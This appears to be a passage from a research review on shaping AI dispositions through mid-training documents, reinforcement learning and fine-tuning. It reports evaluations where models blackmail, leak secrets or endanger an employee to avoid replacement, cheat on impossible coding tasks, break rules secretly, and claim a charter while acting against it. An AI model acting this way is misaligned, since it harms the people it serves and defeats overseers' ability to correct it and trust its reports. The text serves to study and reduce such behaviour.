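The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that carried over to questions they weren't written for. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 percent may reflect the lack of a clear disposition. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence, though filtering had a smaller effect than adding good examples.

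All four models then had the same post-training, with two passes over 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning on 270,000 pairs. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model given aligned documents did so 9 percent of the time. The gap was smaller than before post-training but still large. The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, while the synthetic documents dealt with the same risks as the test. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

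The model trained on documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the baseline. The researchers suggest that a model may need to learn what bad behaviour looks like before post-training can target it. The order of training also mattered, since adding such documents only towards the end caused lasting harm. In an earlier round that used the documents only in mid-training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 60 percent of the time without a system prompt, compared with 46 percent for the baseline.

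Aligned documents worked almost as well when added only in the last 1 percent of base-model training. The rate after post-training was 15.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents appeared throughout. A developer could just as well call that last step the beginning of post-training, so the result is better evidence for the value of these documents than for any special role of pretraining. The documents also slightly lowered average scores on seven capability tests, by 2 to 4 points.

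### The same documents before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) covers reinforcement learning and training on long reasoning, neither of which Tice and colleagues tested. Its experiment started with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, that had gone through standard pretraining on undisclosed data. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

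The results depended on the kind of test:

- On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models came out in the expected order, but closer together and all with much higher alignment scores.
- On seven chat tests, both document-trained models did at least as well as the third. They differed clearly from each other on only two. The model given aligned documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one given misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's well-being.
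- On agentic tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the average scores didn't differ significantly.

Documents about badly behaved AI should have made the model behave worse in chat if they worked by giving it a character to imitate, but they did not. OpenAI suggests that documents about either well or badly behaved AI might make alignment more salient to the model, or might just make it better at recognising tests. Additional reinforcement learning mattered more than the choice of documents. It improved alignment on every chat test except blackmail, even though it rewarded correct answers and had no explicit safety component.

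This result is a real problem for the view that dispositions are settled early, but it comes from testing only one kind of document. The researchers also note that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

### Teaching a model the reasons for a rule

Anthropic has tried training models on documents that explain the principles behind an assistant's behaviour. Its method, model spec mid-training, trains a model on synthetic documents discussing its specification (the developer's description of how it should behave) before SFT on examples of that behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first tried this with preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on different documents. One set attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to pro-American values. Both copies then had identical SFT on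 statements of preference, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie.

The first copy preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The SFT data fitted both explanations, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalised from. Training on the documents without the cheese examples had a weaker effect.

The same researchers (this Li is not the one at Bilibili) then used a more serious test. The model acts as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The training conversations were simple exchanges with a user, with no such situation. The table shows how often two Qwen models acted harmfully. Neither model's training data are public, so we can't rule out that the models had already learned something about how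 assistants should behave.

| Model | No added training | SFT with written reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor SFT alone came close to the combined result. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed far fewer SFT examples to reach a given score, about 40 times fewer for Qwen2.5. But with enough SFT examples containing written reasoning, Qwen3 did equally well without the documents, and both approaches brought the score to almost zero. The documents may therefore have made SFT more efficient without adding anything that a larger SFT dataset couldn't, though a harder test might still show a difference.

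Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar work on Anthropic's models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in such tests because safety training had covered chat but not the use of tools. They argue that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, often from science fiction, about how an AI would behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

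Post-training data could be just as effective. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations like those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Transcripts that also gave good ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, did at least as well. This supports LIMA's corollary about small datasets, since Claude Sonnet 4 must already have been able to reason about ethics. But transcripts showing the same decision had very different effects depending on whether they gave good reasons, which suggests that the model was learning more than which action to take.

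### Why the results differ

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas in OpenAI's experiment the effects mostly disappeared. Anthropic chose reinforcement learning tasks that target harmlessness, so the training pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's tasks were about getting correct answers. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described the assistant's own principles and the reasons for them, and OpenAI's described other AI systems making particular choices. Either difference could explain the results, and neither company varied just one of them.

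Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, controlled more of these factors. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly, and others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, and 190 million tokens of mid-training. They then gave the model general instruction tuning and 8,192 examples of assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew.

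In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92 percent of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. But when 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, favoured the opposite motive, those figures fell to 13 and 46 percent.

The 164 examples were the only ones in the task training that distinguished between the two motives, since the other 8,028 fitted either. This helps explain how they could outweigh 190 million tokens. The result is what one would expect if a small amount of tuning can select among behaviours a model has already learned. It also means the early documents provided only a default, which a little contrary evidence could replace.

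The charter-trained model described and endorsed the charter in chat about as often after it began to choose profit as it had before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether mid-training could teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. After fine-tuning on five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time if its mid-training had included documents about the charter and 19 percent if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them. Fine-tuning alone taught the models to follow the five demonstrated clauses.

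Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence further. When a different Gemma model answered without writing out its reasoning, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after SFT on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same task. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

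Most of these experiments had one training run per condition, and the invented charter had no support in the rest of the model's training data. Honesty or concern for others, which appear throughout ordinary text, might be harder to displace. The researchers also say that AI companies may have more effective methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

### Why safety training wears off

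The superficial safety alignment hypothesis treats safety separately from the rest of alignment and holds that a small number of components in the network are enough to make a model safe. Its proponents report that freezing some of these components during later fine-tuning helps preserve safety. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer could reproduce Llama-2-Chat's safety. However, if a small change is enough to make a model safe, another small change may undo that safety.

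Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a mathematical explanation for this. In their theory, new training data pull a model's behaviour in one direction while a "rebound force" pushes it back from its current state. The rebound is stronger when the model's safe answers are all alike. The rebound also works in reverse, so a model that fine-tuning has misaligned should return to good behaviour quickly.

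The researchers tested this on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, after a first round of instruction tuning. Models trained on more varied safe answers became safer and lost that safety more slowly in later fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to safety. The researchers left Qwen3-8B-Base out of the safety tests because the released base model already had safety alignment. A test that begins at post-training can't show where such a model's safety came from.

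A safer base model may also make an assistant's safety more robust to further fine-tuning. In the earlier round of Tice and colleagues' experiment, further fine-tuning on multiple-choice and Python questions raised the baseline assistant's rate of misaligned choices back to roughly that of its base model. The version trained on text about aligned AI didn't get worse, but in that round most other discussion of AI had also been filtered out of its training data.

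Later training can reverse a model's behaviour without fully erasing what the model learned earlier. Huang and colleagues trained models to be safe, reversed the training until their safety scores were back near the starting level, and then repeated the safety training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models became safe again. Similarly, models that had been misaligned and then corrected became misaligned again after only a few steps of misalignment training. Two models that behave identically may therefore differ in how easily further training can change their behaviour.
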